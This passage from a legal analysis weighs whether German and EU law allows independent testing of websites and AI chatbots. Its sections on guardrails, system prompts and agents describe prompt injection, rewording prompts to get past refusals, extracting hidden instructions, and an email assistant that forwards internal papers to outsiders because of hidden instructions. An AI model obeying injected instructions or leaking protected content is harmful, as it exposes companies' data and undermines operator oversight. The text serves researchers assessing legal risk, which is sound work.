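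The answer is less certain if the site has a login but fails to check which customer is requesting an invoice. A prosecutor could argue that the login secures all the invoices and that the visitor got around it. The defence would reply that she logged in with her own password and that the operator never built a barrier between customers. According to HGI, researchers at Bochum simulate attacks on online accounts with accounts of their own. This precaution avoids much of the dispute, because a researcher with two accounts can check whether one can open the other's invoice without opening a stranger's.

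Injection tests send input that a badly written application will treat as a command, typically to its database. If the database sits behind access security and the test succeeds, the tester has got around that security. Because the possibility of access is enough, she may have completed the section 202a offence before reading any records. A failed test is not an offence under that section, since German law punishes an attempt at an offence of this grade only where the statute provides for it, and section 202a does not. Oddly, a server-side scan that works by trying a flaw can therefore breach section 202a only at the servers it correctly identifies as vulnerable. Sections 303a and 303b do punish attempts, so a test designed to write or delete something carries a legal risk even when it fails.

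Deliberate overload is the most serious case. Someone who floods a shop's server without the shop's consent to see when it fails risks prosecution under section 303b. She could argue that she did not intend harm, but that defence is difficult if she knew the shop would go offline. If a careful scan unexpectedly crashes a fragile server, the operator would have to rely on a civil claim for damages, because negligent disruption is not a crime under section 303b.

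### Whether a guardrail secures data

The least intrusive way to test an AI service resembles reading public web pages. A user asks an ordinary question through her own account, and the provider's system generates an answer for her. She overcomes no access protection, even if the terms of service forbid automated prompts and she uses a program to send the question.

The offences are harder to apply to prompts meant to draw out content that the provider has tried to block. Lawyers and engineers call some of these prompt injections. Heuking's *When AI Is Hijacked* (2026), an article from a German law firm, uses the term for inputs or outside content that make an AI system behave in ways its operator did not intend. The firm treats this as a compliance and liability risk for companies that use AI and advises them to have their systems attacked in tests. The article does not discuss whether writing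 such a prompt is a crime. Arguments on that question have to draw on the elements of section 202a and, with some caution, on American writing about a similar statute.

A prosecutor could build a respectable case for treating a guardrail as access security. The definition of access security covers precautions built into a computer system, even if they sometimes fail, and overcoming a barrier includes going around it. The Bundestag's research service says that a precaution counts only if it forces every offender into a form of access that the entitled person recognisably wanted to prevent. A user whose plain question is refused, and who then has to find an unusual way of asking it, seems to fit this description. The provider has made its wishes known both in the refusal and in the clause of its terms against bypassing safeguards. The ease of the trick would not help the user much, given the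 Federal Court of Justice's view on difficulty.

But it is hard to say which data she has accessed. Section 202a requires data that somebody has stored or is transmitting. The model computes an answer about the dose of a medicine only after the question arrives, and the provider's server then sends it to the person who asked. The model's weights are stored data, but the user never sees them. Sometimes a model reproduces a passage from its training material word for word, and a prosecutor could argue that this passage was stored in the model in encoded form. That argument would apply only to such passages, not to every unwanted answer.

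The guardrail's purpose also matters, because a precaution must serve to keep unauthorised people away from data and must clearly show an interest in keeping that data secret. A filter against dangerous medical advice exists to protect patients and the provider's reputation. The provider wants to stop its product from giving that advice to anyone, but it has no interest in keeping the advice secret, and a user could find much of it in a library. Such a filter controls the model's output but does not secure data within the meaning of the statute.

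American authors have mostly reached a similar conclusion under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls it "a stretch" to describe such prompting as hacking, since the user does not bypass any restriction in the code or use a false password. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* notes that many attacks on AI may not require unauthorised access.

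*Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) takes the risk of prosecution more seriously. It suggests that prosecutors could treat a manipulated image that deceives a bank's AI system as code that causes damage. It also cites American courts that had treated a breach of terms of service as exceeding authorised access, a phrase the US Supreme Court has since read more narrowly in Van Buren v. United States (2021). The argument about damage would not help a German prosecutor with section 202a, which does not concern damage. Section 303a would require a change to someone else's data, but a question typed into one's own chat window changes only one's own conversation.

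Section 1 of the German *Criminal Code* is a further reason for caution. It allows an act to be punished only if the law made it criminal beforehand. The constitution contains the same principle, and German courts derive from it a ban on extending an offence by analogy to the accused's disadvantage. A judge who finds evading a guardrail as bad as breaking a password can therefore convict only if the evasion falls within the words "access to data". The better view is that evading a guardrail that only blocks a type of content does not fall within those words.

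Even when a prompt does not breach the hacking offences, the material it produces can be illegal regardless of how it was obtained. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) examines AI-generated images of child sexual abuse under German criminal law, which prohibits the material itself. A researcher who tests whether an image generator will produce such images could commit an offence if it does, regardless of the guardrail's legal status. A safe harbour limited to the hacking offences would not protect this kind of test.

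### Hidden instructions, other users and agents

Most chatbots work under a system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider writes and the user does not normally see. The missing elements of the offence can be present here. The system prompt is a stored text, and a provider that tells the model to keep it confidential does not intend it for users. Whether it has access security depends on how the provider protects it. An instruction to the model not to reveal the text documents an interest in secrecy, but it may be too unreliable to count as protection that appears capable of working. A separate program that checks each answer and removes any part of the system prompt is much more likely to count. Someone who deliberately gets past such a program to read the text runs a real risk under section 202a. Nobody runs that risk if the model recites its instructions in reply to an innocent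 question.

The same reasoning applies to documents that a company connects to its chatbot. If the software releases each document only to users with the right permissions, it secures the documents in much the way a password does. If the company has given the chatbot every document and only instructed it not to reveal confidential ones, it is doubtful whether those documents are secured.

Another user's conversations are a clearer case. They are stored, they are not meant for the tester, and the provider separates accounts by login and by controls on its servers. A tester who intentionally gets around those controls with a prompt has gained access to secured data, just as if she had used a flaw in the website. If a stranger's conversation appears unexpectedly, she lacks intent, at least the first time. Repeating the prompt to see whether it works again would be a poor idea. The sensible test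 uses two accounts that both belong to the team.

An agent is an AI system that uses other software to carry out tasks such as reading email or filling in forms. Testing one can affect people who have no contract with the tester and have not consented. Heuking gives the example of an email assistant that forwards internal papers to outsiders because of hidden instructions in a message or document. The outsiders, who have no permission to read the papers, obtain them by using the assistant's permission.

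Lawyers could compare this to a caller persuading an employee to send her a confidential file. The caller obtains the file without breaking any technical security, and the Bundestag's research service says the requirement to overcome access security is meant to exclude cases in which people get secured data in some other way. On that comparison, deceiving an assistant falls outside section 202a. Lawyers could instead treat the assistant as a badly designed part of the company's software, so that the outsider gets around the login by exploiting a flaw. A court could disagree, but this second view seems more convincing because an assistant that follows instructions in an email is processing input as software does, and nobody in the company decided to share the file.

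Section 303a becomes relevant if the agent deletes or changes records. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* notes that only natural persons can be criminally liable in German law. Neither the agent nor the university can therefore be convicted, and the risk falls on individual team members. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that a user who commits the act with the necessary intent is liable, but that liability becomes complicated when the AI goes beyond what the user meant. In German law, a tester who asked an agent to look up a delivery date would not be liable if the agent decided to cancel the order, unless she had foreseen and accepted that outcome. Test agents should therefore work on copies of a system or, with consent, on a third party's system.

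The remaining case is a banned user who returns under a new account, against the provider's wishes. The Bundestag's research service states that evading organisational measures or registration duties does not count as overcoming access security, and opening another account through the normal registration page seems to be this kind of evasion. It also states that entering a paid database without a proper subscription does count as overcoming access security. A banned researcher who registers again and pays is therefore in a much better position than one who finds a way to use the paid service without paying. Using another person's identity or payment details could involve different offences.

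### Directive 2013/40/EU and breaches of terms

Germany's 2007 reform of these offences implemented the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime and an EU framework decision on attacks against information systems. Directive 2013/40/EU, which replaced the framework decision in 2013, obliges member states to punish intentional access without right, interference with systems or data, interception, and the supply of tools for these acts. Germany already had the necessary offences, so it changed little apart from raising the maximum sentence under section 202c from one year to two.

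Article 3 of the directive, on illegal access, resembles section 202a. It applies where someone enters an information system by infringing a security measure, and it lets states leave minor cases unpunished. However, it protects systems, while section 202a protects data, including data on a disk or memory stick. The directive defines conduct as "without right" if the system's owner has not authorised it. Taken literally, this could cover any visitor who breaks the owner's terms.

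Recital 17, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law, deals with that problem. It states that the directive does not impose criminal liability on people who act without criminal intent, such as a tester whom a company has engaged to test its security. It also states that breaching access restrictions in a user policy or terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if the breach would be the sole basis for the proceedings.

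This is the most helpful sentence in the directive for independent probing, but the words "sole basis" limit it to people who broke a contract and did nothing else. If a user also got past a technical barrier, the prosecution could rely on more than the terms. A provider that wanted the user punished would therefore argue that its guardrail is a security measure, which would again raise the question of what guardrails secure.

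The Court of Justice held in Nilsson (1998) that the preamble to an EU act, which contains its recitals, has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the act's provisions. It added in Deutsches Milch-Kontor (2005) that a preamble cannot justify reading those provisions against their wording. Courts do use recitals to choose between possible meanings of an article, and German judges must interpret the Criminal Code in line with a directive as far as the Code's wording allows. Recital 17 could therefore support a narrow reading of "unauthorised" or "access security" in a doubtful case, but it could not stop the German parliament from making breach of terms a crime. The directive sets only minimum rules, so member states may criminalise more conduct than it requires.

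German researchers hardly need the recital for a simple breach of terms, because section 202a applies only if they overcome access security, and a contract clause is not access security. The recital would be more useful to someone drafting a legal safe harbour, as a precedent in EU law for the principle that breaching a company's standard terms should not by itself make someone a criminal.

### The 20,000 prompts

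Most of the team's prompts are questions that a worried patient might ask. They don't give the team access to anyone else's data, even though a script sends them and the provider bans automation. Section 303b does not apply because the study sends prompts too slowly to seriously disrupt the service, and the team does not intend to harm it. Section 202c does not apply either, because the script is an ordinary program with a lawful purpose.

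The prompts that reword a question after a refusal carry slightly more risk. On the better reading they are also lawful, because the guardrail they test blocks medical advice and does not protect stored data. The team could lower the risk further by not trying to extract the system prompt, which it does not need to count dangerous answers, or other users' conversations, which it has no reason to seek. If personal details turn up anyway, it should stop that line of questioning and not repeat it to confirm the result. For a separate follow-up study on whether the chatbot leaks patients' histories, the team should use its own invented accounts or get the provider's consent.

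An investigation is more likely than a conviction. Golla considers a long initial investigation under section 202a or 202c quite realistic, even if the researchers' conduct turned out to be lawful. Prosecutors normally pursue an offence under section 202a only if the injured party formally requests prosecution, though they can proceed without a request if they see a special public interest. A provider's written promise not to make such a request would remove the most likely trigger for a case, even if the promise did not amount to consent.

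## Terms of service and property rights: when a ban on testing binds

A provider can sue a tester who agreed to its terms and then broke them, but the breach is not in itself a hacking offence. A German court would look for a contract, check whether the ban became part of it, and then decide whether the ban is fair enough to enforce. Copyright, database rights and trade secrets also bind people who never agreed to anything. They have exceptions for users, some of which override a contract.

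### Registration, links and open pages

The most useful German authority on registration is *World of Warcraft II* (2017), a decision of the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof). A company called Bossland sold bots that completed tasks and gathered resources in World of Warcraft while the player was away. The game's terms forbade bots. The court had to decide whether the players had validly agreed to that ban before it could rule on Bossland.

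Players first bought a program for their own computers and then registered on the game company's server. To finish registering, they had to agree to three sets of rules. Bossland argued that the buyers had already paid for the right to play, so rules shown later could not limit that right. The court found two separate contracts. The player paid a dealer once for the program and, from level 21, paid the game company a monthly fee for using its server. The rules came too late for the first contract but became part of the second.

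The court applied section 305(2) of the Civil Code, under which standard terms become part of a contract only if the company expressly points them out when the contract is made, the customer has a reasonable chance to read them, and the customer agrees to them. Registering for a chatbot account through a form easily meets this test. It probably doesn't matter that the ban on bypassing safeguards is often in a separate usage policy, since the Federal Court of Justice accepted a clearly visible link on an order page in 2006 (I ZR 75/03). A ban added later is less certain to bind the user. In 2021, the same court struck down a bank's clause that treated customers' silence as consent to almost any change in the terms (XI ZR 26/20).

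A notice on an open page usually binds nobody, as Maass and colleagues argued for PrivacyScore. Elvinger Hoss, a Luxembourg law firm, adds that the operator has to prove that the visitor knew the terms and accepted them. In the website study, the operator would have to prove this about a program that only fetched one page.

Chatbots that work without an account are harder to classify. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to visitors without one in April 2024, and Google did the same for a basic version of Gemini in 2025. Claude's website, by contrast, required an account when Anthropic launched it in 2023. Without registration, the provider has no record of a user ticking a box to accept the terms. But ChatGPT's page for such visitors has carried a notice that anyone who sends a message agrees to the terms. A court could treat sending the message as acceptance, because the visitor sees the notice before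 acting and receives a service in return. The opposite view is that a person who types a question into an open page does not intend to make a contract. The first view seems slightly stronger when the notice is beside the input box, and much weaker when it is at the foot of the page.

Even if the terms did not bind a researcher who used OpenAI's service without an account, she might not want to test that version. OpenAI announced that it would block more kinds of requests for these visitors, so her results might not hold for subscribers.

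### Ryanair's two lawsuits over scraping

The main rulings on automated access against an operator's wishes come from disputes between low-cost airlines and travel websites. Ryanair required visitors to its website to tick a box accepting terms that prohibited screen scraping (automated data extraction) for commercial purposes, but travel websites scraped the site anyway.

The German defendant, Vtours, searched Ryanair's site for its customers and booked flights for them. *BGH* (2014), a blog post by the legal scholar Martin Husovec, describes the case. The higher regional court in Hamburg held that Vtours had not infringed any database right but had competed unfairly by hiding from Ryanair that it meant to resell the flights. The Federal Court of Justice reviewed only the unfair competition ruling and disagreed with it (I ZR 224/12). It weighed the interests of the companies, consumers and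 the public, and found that the booking site made prices more transparent, which Ryanair's interest in showing visitors its advertising and selling them extras did not outweigh. The court held that ignoring the airline's terms was not enough to make the competition unfair.

The court did say that getting past a technical barrier against ordinary search services could be unfair. Ryanair's tick-box did not count as one, as Koster (2014) also reported in a German business law journal. Husovec suggests that a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, might have changed the result. The judges sent the case back to the Hamburg court to examine whether Vtours had misled customers or unfairly exploited Ryanair's work.

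This ruling helps researchers, but it concerned only unfair competition, so it does not release anyone from terms they have accepted.

Bossland lost under the same body of law three years later. The Federal Court of Justice repeated that breaking terms is not normally unfair, but found that bots spoiled a game whose players compete under common rules. It added that interfering with a competitor's product is usually unfair if it involves bypassing a safeguard against such interference. The game company ran detection software, and Bossland's bots contained a component that ended the game when the bots risked being detected. Beckendorf (2017) reports in *Supreme Court rules on illegal sale of bot software* that the court prohibited further sales.

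A university that publishes a study is not an AI provider's competitor, so neither ruling exposes it to this kind of claim. A company that sells AI testing is at greater risk. The court treated Bossland as the game company's competitor because both offered software for the same game and the bots could drive away paying players. A firm that sells a tool for probing a particular chatbot might be treated as a competitor for similar reasons, particularly if the tool hides from bot detection.

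Under copyright law, bypassing a technical barrier can be unlawful even when the parties do not compete. In the 2010 Session-ID case (I ZR 39/08), a website offered excerpts from city maps and used temporary session numbers to make visitors enter through its start page. Another company's website bypassed this and linked straight to the maps. The Federal Court of Justice held that the link infringed the right to make the maps available to the public. The barrier only had to make the owner's wishes recognisable, even if it was easy to overcome. But the defendant had opened a protected work to its own visitors. A researcher who collects a chatbot's answers for analysis neither gets through to a protected work nor opens one to the public, so this ruling would be hard to extend to her.

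Ryanair's Dutch case against PR Aviation led to the opposite emphasis. PR Aviation automatically took flight data from Ryanair for its price comparison site and charged a commission on bookings. The Dutch courts found that the data lacked the originality needed for copyright, and that Ryanair had not shown the substantial investment needed for the separate database right. EU law gives lawful users of a protected database some rights that no contract can remove, such as taking insubstantial parts of it. PR Aviation argued that users of an unprotected database must have at least the same freedom.

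In *Ryanair Ltd v PR Aviation BV* (2015), the Court of Justice held that users' rights under the Database Directive balance the owner's rights, so they do not exist where the owner has none. The owner of an unprotected database may therefore restrict its use by contract, "without prejudice to the applicable national law". PR Aviation objected that this would give the owner of a protected database less freedom than the owner of an unprotected one. The court answered that legal protection still has value because it applies automatically, without a contract.

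The judgment removes only one objection to such contracts, the one under EU database law, and leaves the rest to national courts, which in Germany apply the rules on standard terms. It also applies only to those who have accepted the terms. According to Elvinger Hoss, a company that had copied the same flight data from the comparison site would not have been bound by Ryanair's terms. Anyone who analyses chatbot answers published by another team is in a similar position.

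Database rights also matter for the website study, since some of its 20,000 sites will contain protected databases. In 2011 the Federal Court of Justice allowed software that searched several online car markets at once. In Innoweb (2013), the EU court held that a specialised search engine of this kind probably infringed the database right, and Husovec saw an open conflict between the two courts. The EU court softened its position in CV-Online Latvia (2021), ruling that infringement requires a risk to the owner's chance of recovering its investment, which recording a shop's encryption settings does not create.

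### Product tests without the maker's consent

German consumer organisations have tested products for decades without asking the manufacturers. The leading ruling, from 1975, concerned a maker of ski bindings that sued Stiftung Warentest, the country's best-known testing organisation, over a bad result (VI ZR 157/73). The Federal Court of Justice held that a tester may publish an unfavourable comparison if the examination was neutral and competent and the tester made a genuine effort to be objective. The tester does not have to prove that its method was the best one, and it has wide discretion in choosing methods and presenting results as long as its conclusions are defensible.

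The chatbot team could adopt these conditions almost unchanged. Qualified doctors would rate every answer by the same criteria, and the team would take no money from a rival provider. The provider would then have a poor chance of stopping publication by arguing that the study damaged its business.

The ski-binding ruling does not help much against a contractual ban on testing. The tester had bought the bindings, and the manufacturer complained only about the published result, so the court applied tort law and did not have to decide whether a buyer can promise not to test. A chatbot provider deals with each customer directly and can ask for that promise.

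Rulings on test purchases are a little more relevant, because they involve businesses that try to keep testers out. Competitors and trade associations buy goods anonymously to check whether a shop obeys the law. German courts have generally protected them as long as they behave like ordinary customers, even against a shop owner who bans them from the premises. They lose this protection if they act dishonestly. In 2017 the Federal Court of Justice refused to protect a test buyer who had confirmed on a website for business customers that he was buying for a business, and then tried to pass as a consumer (I ZR 60/16). These cases concern unfair competition, not a customer's duties under a subscription, but they show that courts value unannounced testing, which a judge may take into account when deciding whether a ban is fair. They also suggest that a research team should avoid false statements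 when it registers.

### Is a ban on testing fair?

Sections 305 to 310 of the Civil Code let courts strike down unfair standard terms. In the World of Warcraft case, the appeal court left open whether the ban on bots was instead a rule of play, which would be exempt from this review, like the rules of a sports association. The Federal Court of Justice decided that the ban was a standard term, because the game company's rules also determined who could use a paid service and when the company could close an account. The company's interests could conflict with its players' on these points. An AI provider's usage policy also sets rules for access and account closure, so a court would almost certainly review it.

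Under section 305c, a clause does not become part of the contract if it is so unusual that no customer would expect it, and any remaining ambiguity counts against the company that wrote it. Section 307 invalidates clauses that are unclear or that unreasonably disadvantage the customer. Bossland argued that the terms were confusing because some listed "bots" and "cheats" separately while another banned only cheats, and because many players did not know the English words. The court considered the ban clear enough for people who play such games.

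A ban on automated queries would probably survive this review. Its meaning is plain, and providers have ordinary commercial reasons for it, because they sell the chat subscription at a flat price on the assumption that people type their own questions, and they sell automated access separately. The ban would probably stand even if one careful team's slow script harmed no one, because a court reviews the clause for all typical customers, and thousands of scripts running at once would be a problem. The lack of harm from a slow script is still the main argument against the ban. In World of Warcraft, the bots annoyed other players and made the game less attractive, whereas a patient using the chatbot would never notice the team's 20,000 prompts.

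For a ban on bypassing safeguards, the ambiguity rule may matter more than the fairness test. It is unclear whether rewording a question after a refusal counts as bypassing a safeguard, and section 305c resolves that doubt against the provider. A clause that clearly covers such questions is probably still valid, because most customers do not need to defeat a filter and the filter exists partly to protect them.

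A clause that forbade all safety testing, or the publication of test results, would be much easier to attack. It would affect ordinary customers, who have an interest in knowing whether the product they pay for gives dangerous advice. Since 2022, sections 327 and following have given consumers rights when a digital product is defective, and a customer who may not check the product can hardly use those rights. Some software licences have banned the publication of performance tests since the 1980s. A judge who knew the ski binding case might ask what legitimate interest such a ban serves apart from hiding poor results. The Basic Law's protections for research and free expression do not bind companies directly, but courts consider them when they interpret open terms such as "unreasonable".

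German courts do not narrow an unfair clause to the part that would be lawful. If a ban on testing goes too far and its parts cannot stand separately, the whole clause is invalid and the statutory rules replace it under section 306. A provider therefore has its own reason to include an exception for good-faith research, because a narrower clause is more likely to be upheld.

### Consumers, universities and California law

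Section 310(1) gives businesses and legal persons under public law, which include Germany's state universities, less protection than consumers when they open an account. The formal test in section 305(2) does not apply to them, so the terms can bind a university on looser evidence of agreement. The lists of forbidden clauses in sections 308 and 309 mostly apply only to consumers. The general fairness test in section 307 applies to both consumers and organisations, but courts expect organisations to look after themselves better.

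A doctoral student who pays for the account herself may be better protected than her university. Section 13 of the German Civil Code defines a consumer as a person acting mainly outside any business or self-employed profession. An employee is not self-employed, so the student probably counts as a consumer even if she uses the chatbot for her job. The EU rule on choosing a governing law is narrower and protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, so she may not qualify if she opened the account for paid research.

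Whether German fairness review applies depends on which country's law governs the contract. Under the Rome I Regulation, the parties can generally choose any country's law. If a provider directs its business at Germany, however, a consumer living there keeps the protections of German law that a contract cannot remove. A university has no such protection when it deals with a foreign provider, and courts do not normally treat the German rules on standard terms as fundamental enough to override the chosen foreign law. If the business addendum to OpenAI's European terms applies to the university team, a judge would have to assess the ban on automated queries under California law.

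The choice of law in a contract does not determine which law applies to every claim. In the World of Warcraft case, the Federal Court of Justice applied German competition law to an American developer's complaint because the companies' interests conflicted on the German market. Copyright claims similarly follow the law of the country for which the owner seeks protection. In the same lawsuit, a provider could therefore face German exceptions to its copyright claim and rely on California law for its contract claim.

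### What the provider can demand

A provider will usually start by closing the account. The game company's rules allowed it to end the contract and block a player who broke them. Section 314 of the Civil Code lets either side end a continuing contract for a serious reason, but a side that does so over a breach of duty must normally give a warning first. If German law applies, a provider that closes an account on the first day of a slow medical study might therefore be acting too quickly.

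Two rulings on Facebook from July 2021 (III ZR 179/20 and III ZR 192/20) strengthen this argument. Facebook had deleted posts and blocked accounts under its rules on hate speech. The Federal Court of Justice accepted that a private network may set stricter standards than the criminal law, but it struck down the terms because they did not guarantee that Facebook would tell users about a planned block, give reasons and consider their reply. The judges balanced the users' freedom of expression against the company's freedom to run its business. A chatbot account is not a place for public debate, so a court might demand less of an AI provider. A researcher could answer that losing the account ends a study on a matter of public health, and that offering a chance to reply would take the provider little effort.

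A provider can also ask a court to order the researchers to stop. German courts can issue an interim injunction within days, and anyone who disobeys one risks a fine of up to €250,000 or detention. But the order could only enforce the term the researchers broke. If they only broke the ban on automation, the provider could stop the script but would need another legal basis for stopping publication.

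To recover damages, the provider must prove that the breach caused a loss. If it charges one cent for a comparable query through its API, the 20,000 prompts would have cost €200 at list price, and the team has already paid for a subscription. The provider might lose far more if patients cancelled after reading the study. It would have trouble recovering that loss, because a ban on automated queries protects servers and prices and does not protect a company from accurate reports about its product. If the terms fix a lump sum in advance, section 309 requires that a consumer be able to prove the actual loss was smaller.

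### The right to study a program

Copyright law contains the most promising exception. Section 69d(3) of the Copyright Act allows a person entitled to use a copy of a program to observe, study and test how it works in order to find out the ideas and principles behind it. She may do this while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing the program, if she is entitled to do so. Section 69g voids any contract term to the contrary.

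The EU court read the rule behind this section broadly in SAS Institute (C-406/10, 2012). World Programming, a British company, had bought a learning edition of SAS's statistics software whose licence excluded productive use. It studied how the software behaved, without ever seeing the source code, and wrote a competing program. The court held that copyright does not protect a program's functions, and that a licence holder may study them even for a purpose the licence does not allow.

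The Federal Court of Justice followed this in an earlier dispute over Bossland's bots (I ZR 25/15, 2016). Wolters Kluwer's *Germany*, an article on the law publisher's blog, says the judges read section 69d(3) as covering analysis of the game software to develop bots, despite a ban on commercial use in the licence. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Bossland still could not justify its copying because the section allows copying of the computer program, but not of the pictures, music and other audiovisual data that came with it. Wolters Kluwer calls the result a pyrrhic victory for the game company, since the reasoning largely favours people who study software.

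None of this helps a person who only sends prompts very much, because section 69d(3) applies to someone entitled to use a copy, and the model stays on the provider's servers. In its 2017 judgment, the Federal Court of Justice limited the neighbouring rule in section 69d(1), on using a program as intended, to the software the player had acquired and did not extend it to the software on the company's server. By the same reasoning, a chatbot user would have a right to study the app on her phone but not the model on the provider's servers.

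A wider reading is defensible, because the section mentions running a program, and a prompt makes the provider's program run. The EU court also stressed in SAS Institute that nobody should be able to monopolise functions, and a company should not gain that power merely by moving its software from the customer's computer to its own. But the exception exists because running software on one's own machine normally involves copying it, which copyright reserves to the owner. The chatbot user copies nothing and needs no permission under copyright law. The contract restricts her, and section 69g removes contract terms only where they conflict with listed rights. A second difficulty is that counting dangerous answers measures a product's quality, which may not be the same as finding out the ideas and principles behind it.

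A researcher who downloads a model has a much better case because she has a copy. A licence that forbade her to test it would probably be void to the extent that the model counts as a computer program. The code that runs the model plausibly does, but this is less certain for the weights, which are a very large table of numbers.

Section 69e allows decompiling (turning a finished program back into readable code) only to make programs work together. Petersen and colleagues consider it unclear whether section 69d also allows it for finding errors. The EU court partly answered this in Top System (C-13/20, 2021), where it allowed a lawful buyer to decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation, within any limits set by the contract. Searching for unknown security flaws may go beyond that, and the ruling also assumes that the person has a copy of the program.

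### Scientific data mining

Sections 60d and 60g of the Copyright Act were written with universities in mind. Section 60d allows research organisations to copy works they can lawfully access for automated analysis. An organisation must either be non-profit, reinvest its profits in research or have a public-interest mandate, and no company with decisive influence over it may get privileged access to the results. Under section 60g, a copyright owner cannot rely on an agreement that restricts these uses.

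In 2024 the regional court in Hamburg applied section 60d to LAION, an association that compiled a free dataset of image descriptions and links for AI training (310 O 227/23). LAION had downloaded a photographer's picture from an agency website whose terms prohibited automated access. The court considered the copying lawful because LAION pursued scientific research, even though companies could use the dataset too.

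Section 60d lets the website study's team store the text and layout of 20,000 pages for analysis, which copyright would otherwise forbid. Section 69d(6) excludes computer programs from this exception, so the JavaScript on those pages falls under the general data mining rule in section 44b, which lets owners opt out in a machine-readable form. A team that does not need to keep the code can avoid the question of opt-outs by recording only what the scripts do.

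Section 60g helps the chatbot study very little, because it protects only uses that copyright would otherwise restrict. German copyright protects human creations, so a model's answer is usually not a protected work, and the team needs no exception to copy it. The provider could also argue that its ban covers access to the service, not the analysis of answers. Much as in PR Aviation's case, the contract can restrict use of the material because no property right covers it.

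### Testing under the Trade Secrets Act

Section 3 of the Trade Secrets Act allows a person to discover a secret by observing, studying, taking apart or testing a product. The product must be publicly available, or the tester must lawfully possess it and have no duty to limit what she finds out. Petersen and colleagues apply the condition about duties to both kinds of product. The statute's wording, however, applies it only to products in the tester's possession, so even people who have signed a restrictive contract could test publicly available products. Recital 16 of the underlying EU directive supports the opposite reading, because it treats reverse engineering as lawful except where a contract provides otherwise.

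This is the only exception that does not require the tester to have a copy. Anyone can sign up for a public chatbot and test it, so the service is arguably a publicly available product. The opposing argument is that "product or object" means something the tester can hold or install, and that a subscription gives her only a service. A court could reasonably accept the wider reading, since the rule is meant to let people learn what they can from a product on the market.

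Even then, the exception would only mean that the tester has not acquired a trade secret unlawfully. Unlike section 69g, it does not make contrary contract terms void, so a provider could still close her account for breaking the ban on automation.

Most of the chatbot study involves no secrets. A trade secret must be information that is not generally known, has commercial value for that reason, and is reasonably protected by its owner. Answers the chatbot gives to any customer who asks do not fit that definition, and the error rate is the team's own finding. The provider's hidden instructions or the rules of its safety filter might qualify. If the team wanted to publish them, it could invoke section 5, which permits disclosure to reveal unlawful conduct or other wrongdoing when this serves the general public interest. Petersen and colleagues doubt that every security flaw meets this condition.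 Disclosing a filter rule that exposes patients to dangerous advice would be more likely to meet it, but the team would have to show that the public needs to know the rule itself and not just the number of dangerous answers.

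## Data protection law and the personal data that testing collects

A tester who handles personal data must comply with the GDPR, whatever the contract allows. The GDPR covers almost anything a computer does with information about an identifiable living person. Calling up a record counts as processing, so a researcher who opens a stranger's invoice has processed personal data even if they close it at once.

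Most duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data. In a university study this is normally the university, which acts through its researchers. A student who tests a chatbot in her spare time is the controller herself. The exception for purely personal activities no longer covers her once she publishes people's details on the open internet, as the EU Court of Justice held in Lindqvist (C-101/01, 2003). The chatbot provider is also a controller, but for its own copy of the conversations.

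### Names on websites and in chatbot answers

The website study needs only security settings, which describe a machine. The personal data are in the rest of the page, such as the operator's name and address, staff photographs and customers' comments. A scanner that reads the settings and discards the text keeps hardly any of this, mostly just the web address. Companies as such have no rights under the GDPR, but a web address may be a freelancer's own name.

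A server-side scan can expose customer records, and the legal risk depends heavily on how the test works. Hantke and colleagues asked legal experts about a test that reveals a database flaw through a short delay in the server's response. Most experts saw little legal risk, partly because the researcher reads no sensitive information and so does not violate privacy law. Someone who proved the same flaw by downloading the customer table would be processing the data of everyone in it. A member of a conference ethics committee called extracting any kind of personal information an absolute red line.

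The chatbot team can keep real people out of its prompts, but it cannot stop the chatbot from mentioning them in its answers. Statements about a real person are personal data even if they are false. In 2025 a Norwegian man complained to his data protection authority that ChatGPT had described him as the murderer of his own children.

A follow-up study on leaks would have to put real names in its prompts, which would pass those names to the provider. The team could avoid most of this problem by asking only about its own members and volunteers who have consented.

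### Whether the model itself contains personal data

Authorities disagree about whether storing a language model counts as processing personal data. In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that it does not, because a model holds only numerical relations between fragments of words, and none of these carries information about a particular person. On this view, people could demand access or erasure for a system's inputs and outputs but not for the model.

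The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took a stricter position that December in Opinion 28/2024. The Board said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the data from the model or obtain them through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities have to decide this case by case, and the evidence they should consider includes the results of tests designed to extract training data from the model.

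In November 2025, the Munich regional court ruled on a related question in a lawsuit by the music rights society GEMA against OpenAI over song lyrics. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights and that this was a copy under copyright law. A court deciding a data protection case need not follow the ruling, but it is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's account. The Board's approach also seems more convincing because it allows for differences between models, some of which memorise far more than others.

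The chatbot team can mostly ignore the dispute because it never holds the model, and a real person's details in an answer are personal data on either view. A team that downloads a model faces more legal risk, since on the Board's view the university might become a controller for data about people it cannot name. Outside testers can also cite the opinion to support their work, because under it a provider that calls its model anonymous must be able to show that it is, partly through extraction tests.

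### Legitimate interests and public tasks

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. The team cannot realistically rely on consent when it does not know in advance whose details it will find.

Private researchers will usually rely on Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. It requires that they have a legitimate interest, that the processing is necessary for it, and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Finding out how secure websites are, or how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, easily qualifies as a legitimate interest.

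A careless project fails the necessity test. The website team does not need to store names found on the pages it visits. The chatbot team needs the text of the answers, but seldom the identity of anyone mentioned in them. If a flaw exposes records, seeing one by accident may be unavoidable, but viewing a second adds nothing to the proof of the flaw. The website team has a stronger case in the balancing test because operators published the pages themselves and expect search engines to read them, whereas a person whose private conversation leaks out of a chatbot did not expect others to read it.

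Article 6(1)(f) does not apply to public authorities performing their tasks, and most lawyers count German state universities among them. Maass and colleagues relied on it for PrivacyScore's published results even though all three worked at public universities. Their conclusion probably still holds, because a state university can use Article 6(1)(e), which covers tasks in the public interest, together with the state laws that make research one of its tasks. Those laws also require necessity and a weighing of interests, so the analysis is much the same.

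### Research privileges and health data

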